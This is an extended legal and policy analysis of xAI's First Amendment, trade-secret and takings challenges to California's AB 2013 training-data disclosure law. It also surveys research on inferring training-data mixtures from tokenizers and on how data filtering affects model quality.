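*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) helps both sides. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial topic. But the Court also said it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or "purely factual and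 uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". That passage does not limit such disclosures to correcting deception. xAI concedes in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief that *Zauderer* may cover health and safety warnings, citing this page of *NIFLA*, but omits the half of the sentence about commercial products.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the newest case and probably the least informative. Texas and Florida had required social media platforms to explain their decisions to remove users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts to consider whether the explanations would unduly burden expression, citing *Zauderer*. Because nobody had accused the platforms of misleading advertising, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology counts the case as an application of *Zauderer* outside that context. But the Court addressed the point in a single sentence, and Justice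 Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer* altogether.

The Ninth Circuit has been clearer. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it held that *Zauderer* applies even when the government isn't trying to prevent deception. The case was about a notice in mobile phone shops telling customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court also read *NIFLA* narrowly, to mean that a disclosure isn't controversial just because people disagree about its subject.

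A larger panel of the court agreed on the scope of *Zauderer* in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019) but still ruled against the city. San Francisco had required advertisements for sugary drinks to devote 20 per cent of their area to a health warning. The evidence indicated that a warning half that size would have worked, so the judges found the larger one unduly burdensome.

A more worrying precedent for California is *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, so California law required a warning that the chemical was "known to the state of California to cause cancer". The federal Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators disagreed with the classification. The warning was technically true, since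 "known to the state" had a statutory meaning, but an ordinary shopper would have taken it to mean that glyphosate causes cancer. A divided panel held that the warning was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, applied *Central Hudson* and ruled against the state, which could have publicised its own view without making companies publicise it.

AB 2013 avoids most of this problem because a developer describes its data in its own words and can add context. Whether a company bought a dataset is also not a matter of scientific dispute. The risk would rise if California published a template with loaded wording, such as a box labeled "contains biased data".

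### New York's pricing notice

A recent New York case shows how quickly a lawsuit can end under *Zauderer*. Some retailers use a customer's personal data to estimate the most they would pay, which critics call surveillance pricing. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires these retailers to display this notice in capital letters: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

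The National Retail Federation challenged New York's surveillance pricing law on First Amendment grounds. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, holding that the federation had not plausibly alleged a violation, as Stempel reported for Reuters. He found that the notice required by the law reasonably serves the state's interest in helping consumers understand how retailers set prices, according to Dabo (2025), in *Court rejects retailers’ bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*. New York didn't have to prove that the notice would change how anyone shops.

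The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit that month, and by February 2026 both sides had filed their main briefs. Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) calls the notice "ominous" and argues that Judge Rakoff used the wrong standard of review when New York had shown no public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the state.

The case is an imperfect match for AB 2013. New York's notice is a single sentence next to a price, so it fits even a fairly narrow reading of *Zauderer* under which the state may require sellers to add facts to a sales message. A training data summary is longer and stands alone. But both laws require companies to disclose a process that people cannot see from the product, and Judge Rakoff didn't think the state needed a study to justify that kind of disclosure.

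### Why Judge Bernal chose the harder test

Judge Bernal almost adopted *Zauderer*, writing that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. He held back because the Supreme Court had made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also noted that in *Milavetz* the Court had mentioned an earlier case where it applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that wasn't misleading.

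Neither reason is very strong. The earlier case, *In re R.M.J.* (1982), was about Missouri's limits on the content of lawyers' advertisements, so it is weak authority on which test governs an order to disclose. *CTIA* binds every trial judge in the circuit until the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel overrules it. His caution is still understandable, since the panels in *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* had applied, or would later apply, intermediate scrutiny to compelled factual reports.

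Under *Central Hudson*, he gave little weight to xAI's claim that its information would have no value to consumers. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model by reading about its datasets. But he recognised that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest. The state would have to want transparency for some further purpose, and he thought the litigation might show that it did.

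He saw only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win because the evidence suggested that the summaries might help somebody, but didn't show how much they would help or what the downsides would be. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in March.

### California's reasons, and the evidence for them

The state's main argument is that disclosure helps consumers choose between AI systems. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, said that people could use the summaries to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. She also expected the summaries to help customers decide how far to trust a system and guard against its weaknesses.

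The best evidence for this concerns professional buyers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites advice from the law firm Proskauer that an investment adviser could face compliance questions if it doesn't know whether an AI tool took in confidential market information. It adds that companies in regulated industries may need to check a supplier's data for copyright, health privacy and discrimination risks. These buyers have staff who read such documents. They also have the bargaining power to ask for much more than AB 2013 requires, which somewhat weakens the argument that they need the law.

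The evidence that training data contains personal information is strong, and nobody in the case seriously disputes it. The amici also argue that a model can repeat private details word for word, but they cite a news report about *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which the repeated text was newspaper articles. On personal information, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether their datasets include it, and the datasets of any developer that trained on a large part of the web do. A user would learn more from the required disclosure about data sources, if it revealed that the company trains on its customers' conversations.

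Copyright matters to artists and writers, who want to know whether a company used their work, and to business customers, who want to avoid being sued. As Popular AI points out, the law could give an illustrator a dataset name and collection period to check, but it doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. On the risk to business customers, the amici cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), in which a judge found that a company had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on Westlaw's material. The defendant had built the tool, so the case is only indirect evidence that customers are at risk. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also promise to cover some customers' copyright liability, which suggests that customers worry about copyright but also means that some already have protection.

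Reducing bias is the most awkward interest for the state to assert because xAI treats it as evidence of a political motive. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that bias is usually a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will predict weekend traffic poorly, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. Both examples show why the contents of a dataset matter. But Sokhansanj notes that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias at all. Without that requirement, the law is easier to defend as uncontroversial, but the state will have more trouble showing that it directly reduces bias.

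Child safety is clearly a substantial interest, but its connection to AB 2013 is weak. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, later counted 3,440 realistic AI videos of such abuse in a year, a rise of 26,362 per cent. A parent or journalist could connect a product with Thiel's finding if its summary named LAION-5B, but not if the summary listed only "publicly available images". None of the law's twelve topics covers illegal content.

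The amici raise further interests, including mental health and preventing the misuse of AI to build weapons. CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without data transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it. A court applying *Zauderer* could accept almost any of these interests, but under *Central Hudson* they count only if California itself relies on them. On appeal the state has emphasised informing the public, which it calls "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. California would be wise to develop some of the other interests at trial too, because an interest in transparency alone is close to the curiosity that Judge Bernal said was not enough.

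### Are the summaries useless to consumers?

xAI's complaint describes consumers as "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details about datasets, in words that the National Law Review quotes. There is a lot to be said for this. Someone choosing a chatbot can put the same question to three of them in five minutes, often for free, and will probably learn more from that than from three lists of data sources. Food labels are different in this respect, because nobody can taste how much saturated fat is in a biscuit.

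High-level summaries may also be too similar to help anyone choose between products. Most large developers train on public web pages, which contain copyrighted works and personal information. They all clean their data, and most use synthetic data. California could demand more detail, but that would increase the burden on developers and strengthen xAI's trade secret claim. The state therefore has to show that a summary can be detailed enough to be useful without being too intrusive.

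Testing a chatbot works best on questions whose answers the user already knows. A patient who asks about a rare disease can't easily tell a good answer from a confident wrong one, which supports Judge Bernal's example of medical data. In a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers supporting the state list problems that outsiders cannot reliably detect from a model's answers alone. One is benchmark contamination, in which the training data includes questions from the tests used to measure the model. The model's scores then exaggerate its ability and may mislead consumers who look only at performance.

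But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose whether their data included test questions. The researchers' argument is strong evidence that training data matters to users, but weaker evidence that the twelve disclosures the law requires will give them the information they need. This weakness in the evidence is the best part of xAI's case under *Central Hudson*.

xAI overreaches when it says that there is no difference between curiosity and useful information. The phrase "consumer curiosity" comes from a 1996 case about Vermont's labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, in which the state claimed no health or safety reason for the labels. California does claim that training data affects how well a model works. xAI also cites Brett Kavanaugh, who warned in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), as an appeals judge, that if informing consumers were reason enough, states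 could demand information without end. Yet he voted to uphold the country-of-origin labels in that case, because the government had a long-standing interest in supporting American farmers. The position he took there, that a state needs a purpose beyond disclosure itself, is one that California can probably satisfy.

### How AB 2013 fares under each test

Most of the law should pass *Zauderer* fairly easily, for the same reasons that most of the topics look safe after *Sanchez*. The question about copyrighted material is more sensitive while authors are suing AI companies, but the answer is still a fact, and under *CTIA* a public argument about copyright doesn't make it controversial. The two explanations of purpose are the most likely to fail here too. If they did, the court would apply *Central Hudson*, which is much easier for California to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

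xAI called the law "onerous and economically devastating". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that xAI never explained what the burden was, that it had already posted a disclosure without going out of business, and that developers routinely publish similar information in "model cards", the documents that accompany new models. A Stanford index cited in the same brief weakens the last point, because it found that companies were least transparent about a group of subjects that includes training data. The amici are also too quick to put the burden of proof on xAI. In *NIFLA*, the Court said that the state has to prove that a disclosure is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, and it also struck down a notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres partly because California had offered only a hypothetical justification.

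Even so, it is hard to see how posting a summary would discourage xAI from saying anything. Losing a trade secret is an economic harm and belongs mainly to the property claim. The argument about discouraging speech is stronger for a hobbyist who fine-tunes a free model and might not release it because of the paperwork. xAI, once valued at $250 billion, can't easily make that argument for itself.

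The outcome under *Central Hudson* would be closer. Informing buyers about a product they can't inspect is a substantial interest under *Stolfi*. That decision also helps California at the next step, because the court upheld Oregon's law without empirical evidence that similar laws had lowered drug prices. In *Sanchez*, the judges could rely on emissions studies, which suggests that evidence still makes a state's position safer.

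How well the law fits its purpose depends on the disclosure topic. Knowing when data was collected helps users judge how current a model's knowledge is likely to be. The date a developer first used a dataset is of little use to most users, so this topic could be among the hardest to justify, even though it is nearly immune to objections about opinion. It is also hard to explain why consumers need summaries for old versions of Grok. And xAI could argue that a law letting companies redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does, would inform the public nearly as well. Because the state needs only a reasonable fit, these flaws probably don't invalidate the whole statute, but a judge could narrow it in several places because of them.

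Under current Ninth Circuit law, AB 2013 would probably survive both tests if courts give "high-level" its ordinary meaning. Its chances would worsen if California insisted on long, detailed answers. They could also change if the Supreme Court takes up *Stolfi*, in which it has asked for the Solicitor General's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, writes that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions a term and that the request suggests it is considering review. But Sokhansanj points out that the Court recently declined to revisit the law on compelled disclosure in a case about graphic cigarette warnings.

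### What a trial could prove

If the case returns to Judge Bernal under *Central Hudson*, the most useful evidence would be an experiment. Researchers could give people several chatbots and a task, show half of them the training data summaries, and see whether that group chose a more suitable product or became better at deciding when to trust an answer. A clear improvement would make the law much more likely to survive. If people ignored the summaries or drew the wrong conclusions from them, xAI could argue that the law doesn't directly advance the state's interest.

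The parties could also use evidence from existing summaries, which OpenAI and Anthropic have had online since about the start of 2026. California could call as witnesses hospital purchasing officers, financial advisers or journalists who have used them. xAI could ask how many people opened the pages and whether anyone can name a decision that changed because of them. Low readership wouldn't defeat the state's case if experts and reporters pass on what they find, but the state would need to show that they do.

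xAI has work to do as well. Judge Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. To show that the law goes too far, it would help to have records of the staff hours a summary takes, or to propose a shorter disclosure that serves consumers just as well. In *American Beverage*, what defeated San Francisco was evidence that a smaller warning would have done the job.

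## Is a description of training data a trade secret?

xAI's main fear about AB 2013, that rivals will copy what makes Grok good, belongs to its property claim, and that claim depends on a preliminary point. If the information in a summary isn't a trade secret, xAI has no property for California to take, and a court never reaches the question of compensation.

### What the law protects

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, almost any business or technical information, including compilations and methods, can be a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it, it must be valuable for that reason, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

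The federal act also requires that others be unable to readily discover the information by proper means, which include taking apart a product they lawfully obtained. California's definition omits this requirement. But in *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), which xAI cites on another point, a California appeals court explained that a defendant can still argue in its defence that the information was readily discoverable. So xAI has a weaker claim to any fact about Grok's data that a competent engineer could easily work out from Grok itself.

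The requirement to take secrecy measures is the easiest for xAI to meet. xAI told the court that it limits access to its datasets, runs security alerts, and simulates breaches. But these precautions protect only what the company hasn't published. In its model card for Grok 4 Fast, which its motion cites for test results, xAI disclosed that it trains on public internet data, data that third parties produce for it, data from users and contractors, and data it generates internally. It can no longer claim those facts as secrets.

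### Four things a company may want to hide

xAI's filings treat "dataset information" as a single asset. It is easier to judge the claim after separating the data itself, the list of sources, the proportions in which a developer mixes them, and the recipe for filtering and processing them.

The training data itself is the easiest to protect as a trade secret, but it is also the least relevant here. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to hand over their datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. CAIDP accuses xAI of claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. The accusation is only partly fair, because a collection can be a trade secret even if every item in it belongs to someone else, just as a customer list can be secret even though the customers know their own names. But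 this doesn't help xAI much, because the law doesn't require it to hand over the collection.

The list of sources is closer to what the statute covers, because the statute's first topic is the "sources or owners" of the datasets. A source can be as broad as "the public web" or as narrow as one company that sells medical case notes.

AB 2013 doesn't expressly require developers to disclose proportions, but it does require the number of data points. Readers could calculate the mixture if a developer gave a separate count for each dataset, but not if it gave a single range for the whole collection.

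The recipe covers the rules for discarding pages, the instructions for people who label examples, and the order in which a model sees the data. Companies litigate over this kind of knowledge. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas case between two companies that have developed self-driving trucks, in which the claimed secrets include methods for categorising and labelling road data. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether and why it cleaned or modified its data, but not how.

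Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks this difference in detail decides most of xAI's trade secret claim. Courts accept "nuts and bolts" information as secret more readily than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy a manufacturing instruction but gains little from learning that one exists. If xAI had invented a better rule for selecting data, it could disclose that it filters its datasets and keep the rule secret.

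### xAI's case at its strongest

xAI predicts that if it named its sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". In the reply brief quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026), it listed the amount of data, the sources and "the unique make-up of its datasets" as the secrets it has to protect.

This argument doesn't require a complete list, because even a partial one could do real damage if it included the unusual sources. Suppose a developer uses a hundred ordinary sources and three unusual ones. A rival who read a summary naming only those three would know exactly whom to call. The rival would also save the cost of the search, including the money the first developer spent testing sources that proved useless.

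Using many public sources does not rule out trade secret protection. xAI cites *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2006), in which a federal court in California recognised that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. xAI's decisions about how to mix public and private material, or text, images and audio, could qualify on that basis.

Some of xAI's other support is weaker. xAI relies on protective orders in cases such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where authors sued over the use of their books. The order it cites governed how the authors' lawyers could inspect OpenAI's training data itself, which reveals far more than a summary would. Courts also grant such orders for confidential commercial information that isn't a trade secret.

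xAI's own illustration shows the difficulty. In its example of rival legal models, the less obvious sources were Justia and the Government Publishing Office. Both are free public websites, and most American lawyers know them. A source like that might be a useful tip, but a rival's engineers could find it in an afternoon.

### Why the judge wanted something more specific

In the Ninth Circuit, a company that claims a trade secret must describe it specifically enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. Otherwise, a court can't tell whether the information is secret or whether the defendant's conduct would reveal it. Judge Bernal held that xAI hadn't met this requirement.

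According to PPC Land, the judge pointed to xAI's concession that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". xAI argued that the differences between companies' datasets matter, but it didn't allege that it had a dataset nobody else used, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But he objected to xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" and found the claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled".

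xAI has one decent reply. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that, under the federal act, whether a company has identified its secrets precisely enough is usually a question for summary judgment or trial, after the two sides have exchanged evidence. That helps a company whose opponent wants its case thrown out early. It helps much less when the company itself wants an early order blocking a state law, because then it has to show that it will probably win.

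xAI could have supported its motion without making its secrets public, because courts regularly accept descriptions of trade secrets under seal. The judge and the opposing lawyers can read a sealed filing, but the public can't. xAI could have named one source in such a filing and explained why no competitor had it.

Three weeks after the ruling, xAI referred to its "unique combination of training data" and called its training process "the secret sauce" in its Supreme Court brief in the drug price case. This comes closer to the allegation that Judge Bernal found missing, but it still doesn't identify a specific component. xAI's separate trade secret suit against OpenAI doesn't settle the question either. The judge in that case dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade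 Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI has appealed (MLex, 2026, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*).

California's supporters can also cite OpenAI and Anthropic, which published summaries with no evident harm to their businesses. Hattingh writes that if xAI's disclosure were similar in scope, it would be "highly unusual" for that degree of detail to count as a trade secret. The summaries are good evidence that a company can write one without giving away much, but weaker evidence about what xAI would lose, because the two companies chose what to include and a rival that benefited from reading them would be unlikely to say so.

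### What outsiders can learn from a released model

Some facts about training data are hard to keep secret once a company releases a model. The best-studied leak is through the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times or more. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in the order they were made. If pairs that are common in Russian appear early in the list, the sample probably contained a lot of Russian.

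Jonathan Hayase and colleagues, in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), turned this observation into a method of estimation. They gathered sample texts for each category of interest, such as English, Chinese or Python code, and counted the pairs in each. Let *a₁*, *a₂* and so on be the unknown shares of the categories, and let *cᵢ(p)* be how often pair *p* occurs in category *i* at a given step. If the program merged pair *m* at that step, then *m* must have been at least as common in the whole mixture as any other pair *p*:

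*a₁c₁(m) + a₂c₂(m) + … ≥ a₁c₁(p) + a₂c₂(p) + …*

Each merge yields many such inequalities. A standard optimisation technique, linear programming, then finds the shares that fit them best.

The researchers tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The method's average squared error was at least a hundred times smaller than that of simpler methods. It worked best on mixtures of human languages and less well on mixtures of different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their common pairs. For commercial tokenizers, the researchers estimated that 39 per cent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60 per cent of the data for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code.

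These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For Llama 3, Meta extended an existing tokenizer, and Hayase and colleagues estimated that 48 per cent of the data used for the extension was multilingual. But Meta reported that multilingual text made up only about 8 per cent of the tokens in the model's own training mixture. Meta presumably wanted the tokenizer to handle many languages efficiently. A rival that copied the tokenizer's proportions would have trained its model on a much larger share of multilingual text than Meta did.

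Later researchers have recovered more specific facts. Qingjie Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese tokens from pornography and gambling sites and estimated that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's training data. Meng Tong and colleagues (2025) showed that tokenizers can also reveal whether a particular dataset was in the sample. Individual documents are much harder to detect. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) found that several methods for telling whether a language model had trained on a given text did barely better than guessing in most settings.

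Someone with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also try to find a substitute for its training data. John Morris and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched a public collection for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. On a news classification task, a model trained on the documents they found reached 80 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent with randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent with the real data. They didn't recover the original dataset, but a competitor might be content with one that works nearly as well.

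This evidence weakens xAI's trade secret claim most for broad proportions, such as the rough share of code or of each language, at least where a tokenizer is public. xAI has released the weights and tokenizers of Grok-1 and Grok-2, so outsiders can examine those versions. The evidence helps California much less with the names of private suppliers or the details of a filter, because nobody has shown how to recover those from a finished model.

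### What open projects show about value

To be a trade secret, a fact also has to be valuable because it is secret. Commercial developers rarely publish experiments on which data choices matter, but several research groups release their data and methods, and their comparisons give some idea.

The most open language models are probably the OLMo family, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo 3, released in November 2025, the institute published a corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens, the mixture of roughly 6 trillion that it used for pre-training, the data for later stages, and the code that processed it all. AB 2013 requires far less. Meta published less about Llama 3 than the institute did about OLMo 3, but it disclosed that the training mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text.

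FineWeb (2024), from the company Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Hugging Face had a language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and used the classifier to discard about 92 per cent of FineWeb. The company then trained small models of the same size on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Although both versions came from the same public source, filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent on a test of general academic knowledge and from 46 to 57 per cent on a set of school science questions.

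DataComp-LM (2024) is a competition built around this kind of comparison. Its organisers supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the model and the training procedure, so that only the choice of data could change the result. Their best dataset came from a simple classifier that kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Adding sources with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia and books, improved models trained on weaker selections of web text but made the model trained on their best selection slightly worse. Nvidia also used Common Crawl to build Nemotron-CC, released in December 2024, but combined several classifiers and used a model to rewrite some of the text. A model trained on Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on the same academic test than one trained on the DataComp-LM dataset.

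The proportions in which a developer mixes its sources can be valuable too. In *DoReMi* (2023), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used a small model to choose new proportions for an existing collection of 22 sources, without adding or removing any. A much larger model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average than one trained on the original mixture.

So a competitor learns almost nothing from "we used Common Crawl", but the rule for choosing pages from it can be very valuable. That supports xAI's claim that its cleaning methods are valuable, but it also supports California's position, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose the rule. The open projects also weaken xAI's case. Because of them, the whole industry knows how to remove duplicates, score pages with classifiers and rewrite text with models, so a company that does only these things has no trade secret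 in them.

This evidence is limited because the models in these comparisons were far smaller than Grok and nearly all the data was available to everyone. New sources sometimes help. In 2025, Hugging Face extracted about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files and found that mixing them with web text worked better than using web text alone. Pre-training comparisons are also weak evidence about post-training, where a developer may commission a few thousand difficult problems from specialists. If xAI has a source worth hiding, it is more likely to be a supplier of such problems than another part of the web.

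### Which topics could reveal a secret

Whether one of the twelve topics threatens a trade secret depends mostly on how much detail California expects. For each topic, the table lists an answer that would reveal little next to the detail that might qualify for protection. No court has reviewed the topics one by one, so the table is an assessment based on the law and the technical evidence.

| Topic | Answer that reveals little | Detail that could be a secret |
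|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners (1) | Public web pages, licensed archives, user conversations | The name of a supplier that rivals haven't found |
| Purpose of the datasets (2) | To teach programming | Which dataset improved which skill, and by how much |
| Number of data points (3) | A broad range for the total | Separate counts that reveal the mixture |
| Types of data points (4) | Text, code and images | An original labelling scheme |
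| Purchase or licensing (6) | Yes | The seller, the price and the terms |
| Cleaning and modification (9) | Removed duplicates and poor-quality pages | The classifier, its cut-off score and the instructions for raters |
| Synthetic data (12) | Yes | The seed data, the prompts and the method of checking answers |
| Intellectual property (5), personal information (7), aggregate consumer information (8), collection period (10), first use (11) | Yes, no or a date | Very little |

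The first topic is the most likely to reveal a real secret, because any summary has room for a name and a rival could act on it at once. Disclosing the total number of data points is less risky than xAI claims. It argues that competitors who know the size of its datasets could see what they lack, but they couldn't tell from a total of 20 trillion tokens which data they were missing. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published totals for their models.

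Secrets also lose value with age, even if nobody leaks them. Brown compares the data methods in the Texas trucking case to expertise in vacuum tubes, which stopped being worth much when transistors arrived. Most of what xAI knew in 2023 about mixing data for the first Grok is probably not worth much now either, unless xAI still uses the same sources.

To do better than it did in March, xAI would need to identify at least one such source or method under seal, show that competitors don't already have it, and give some measure of its value to Grok. It would also have to show that California would reject a broader description, because if "licensed legal documents" is enough to comply, xAI can keep the supplier's name secret.

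## Would forced disclosure be a taking?

Suppose a developer overcomes the obstacle that stopped xAI in March. In a sealed filing, it proves that a small company sells it case notes written by specialist doctors, that no rival has found this supplier, and that the notes make its model better at diagnosis. Suppose too that California rejects "licensed medical data" as an answer and demands the supplier's name. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Fourteenth applies that rule to the states. AB 2013 offers no payment, so the developer would argue that California has taken its secret without compensation.

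### Why publication destroys a trade secret

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the only one in which the US Supreme Court has considered an alleged taking of trade secrets. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. Like other property, a trade secret can be sold or put in a trust, and it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if its owner goes bankrupt.

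The value of a trade secret as property lies entirely in keeping it from others. If the owner reveals it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, the property right ends. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still have used its data after publication, for example to design new products, because the law had protected Monsanto's advantage over competitors who didn't have the data.

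The owner of a patent or copyright, by contrast, keeps that right after publication. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI developers depend on trade secrets because patents and copyrights cover so little of what they make. A mathematical process produces a model's weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and patents don't protect abstract ideas. Better ways of choosing data often have no legal protection except trade secrecy.

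Not every loss from disclosure counts as a taking. In a footnote, the US Supreme Court said that if published data show a pesticide to be harmful and sales fall, the company has no claim, because it has lost customers rather than its edge over competitors. The same should be true of an AI developer whose users leave because its summary reveals that it trains on their conversations. It has lost money but no property. If a rival reads the summary and calls the developer's supplier of case notes, the developer may have a claim. This distinction helps California, whose stated aim is to inform customers.

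### The pesticide data

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the federal government and submit test data on health, safety and the environment. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to rely on one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and to disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, sued over both powers.

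The Court asked what the law had provided when Monsanto submitted each batch of data:

| Date of submission | What the law then provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to keep test data secret, and no express power to publish them | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A company could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA then could not publish or use for a competitor without consent | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
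| After 30 September 1978 | Express power to publish most health and safety data | No |

The Court based its decision on Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what a company could sensibly count on when it committed its money or information. Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could count on a promise in the statute. After 1978, it knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for registration. If it valued a secret more than American sales, it could sell the product only abroad.

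The ruling on the earliest data is less convincing, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from it. Before 1972, a criminal statute already forbade federal officials to reveal companies' secrets without legal authority, and in practice officials had kept the data confidential. The majority answered that a heavily regulated industry should have expected the rules to change. O'Connor pointed out that the industry was just as regulated after 1972, a period in which the majority thought companies could reasonably expect secrecy.

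A developer that trained a model before AB 2013 existed can use her argument, because trade secret law protected its data even though no statute promised protection from later legislation. It also has an advantage over Monsanto, which had already given its data to the agency. The developer still has its secret and is objecting to the order to disclose it.

### A syrup label and a cigarette recipe

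The oldest case supporting California is *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919). A syrup manufacturer argued that a Kansas labelling law would take its secret formula. The Supreme Court replied that a manufacturer has "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information" about them. The Court quoted part of this passage with approval in *Monsanto*.

The case is weaker than it sounds because the Court never had to decide what happens to a manufacturer with an actual secret. The label on the syrup, called Mary Jane, already listed the ingredients in order of quantity. The dispute was over whether the label also had to call the product a compound and state where the company made it.

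Companies that want to resist disclosure cite the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish this information if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication wouldn't be a taking. Competitors could already analyse a cigarette's chemical composition but had failed to turn the results into a recipe. The companies said that an ordered list of ingredients would make this much easier, and Massachusetts didn't dispute it.

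The companies won two to one, but each judge reasoned differently. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella used the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about New York's refusal to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Under that test, a court weighs the regulation's economic impact, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action.

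On expectations, Torruella noted that Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. He read *Corn Products* narrowly, since "fair information" might be less than a full list of ingredients. The economic impact could be enormous, because brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. But he found the character of the state's action decisive. Massachusetts could destroy a secret merely by finding that publication *could* help somebody's health. Texas collected similar lists but kept any trade secrets in them confidential, while Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain substances, such as arsenic and lead.

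Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought most of this weighing was unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to require the state to pay for revealing a secret that a company reasonably expects to keep, however good the state's reasons are. He also saw no principled objection to treating publication as an automatic taking.

Judge Kermit Lipez dissented, although he accepted Torruella's test, as Holland & Knight (2004) pointed out. He agreed that publishing the complete lists would almost certainly be a taking. But the companies had challenged the law on its face, and Massachusetts might choose to publish only the harmful ingredients in each brand, which he considered lawful.

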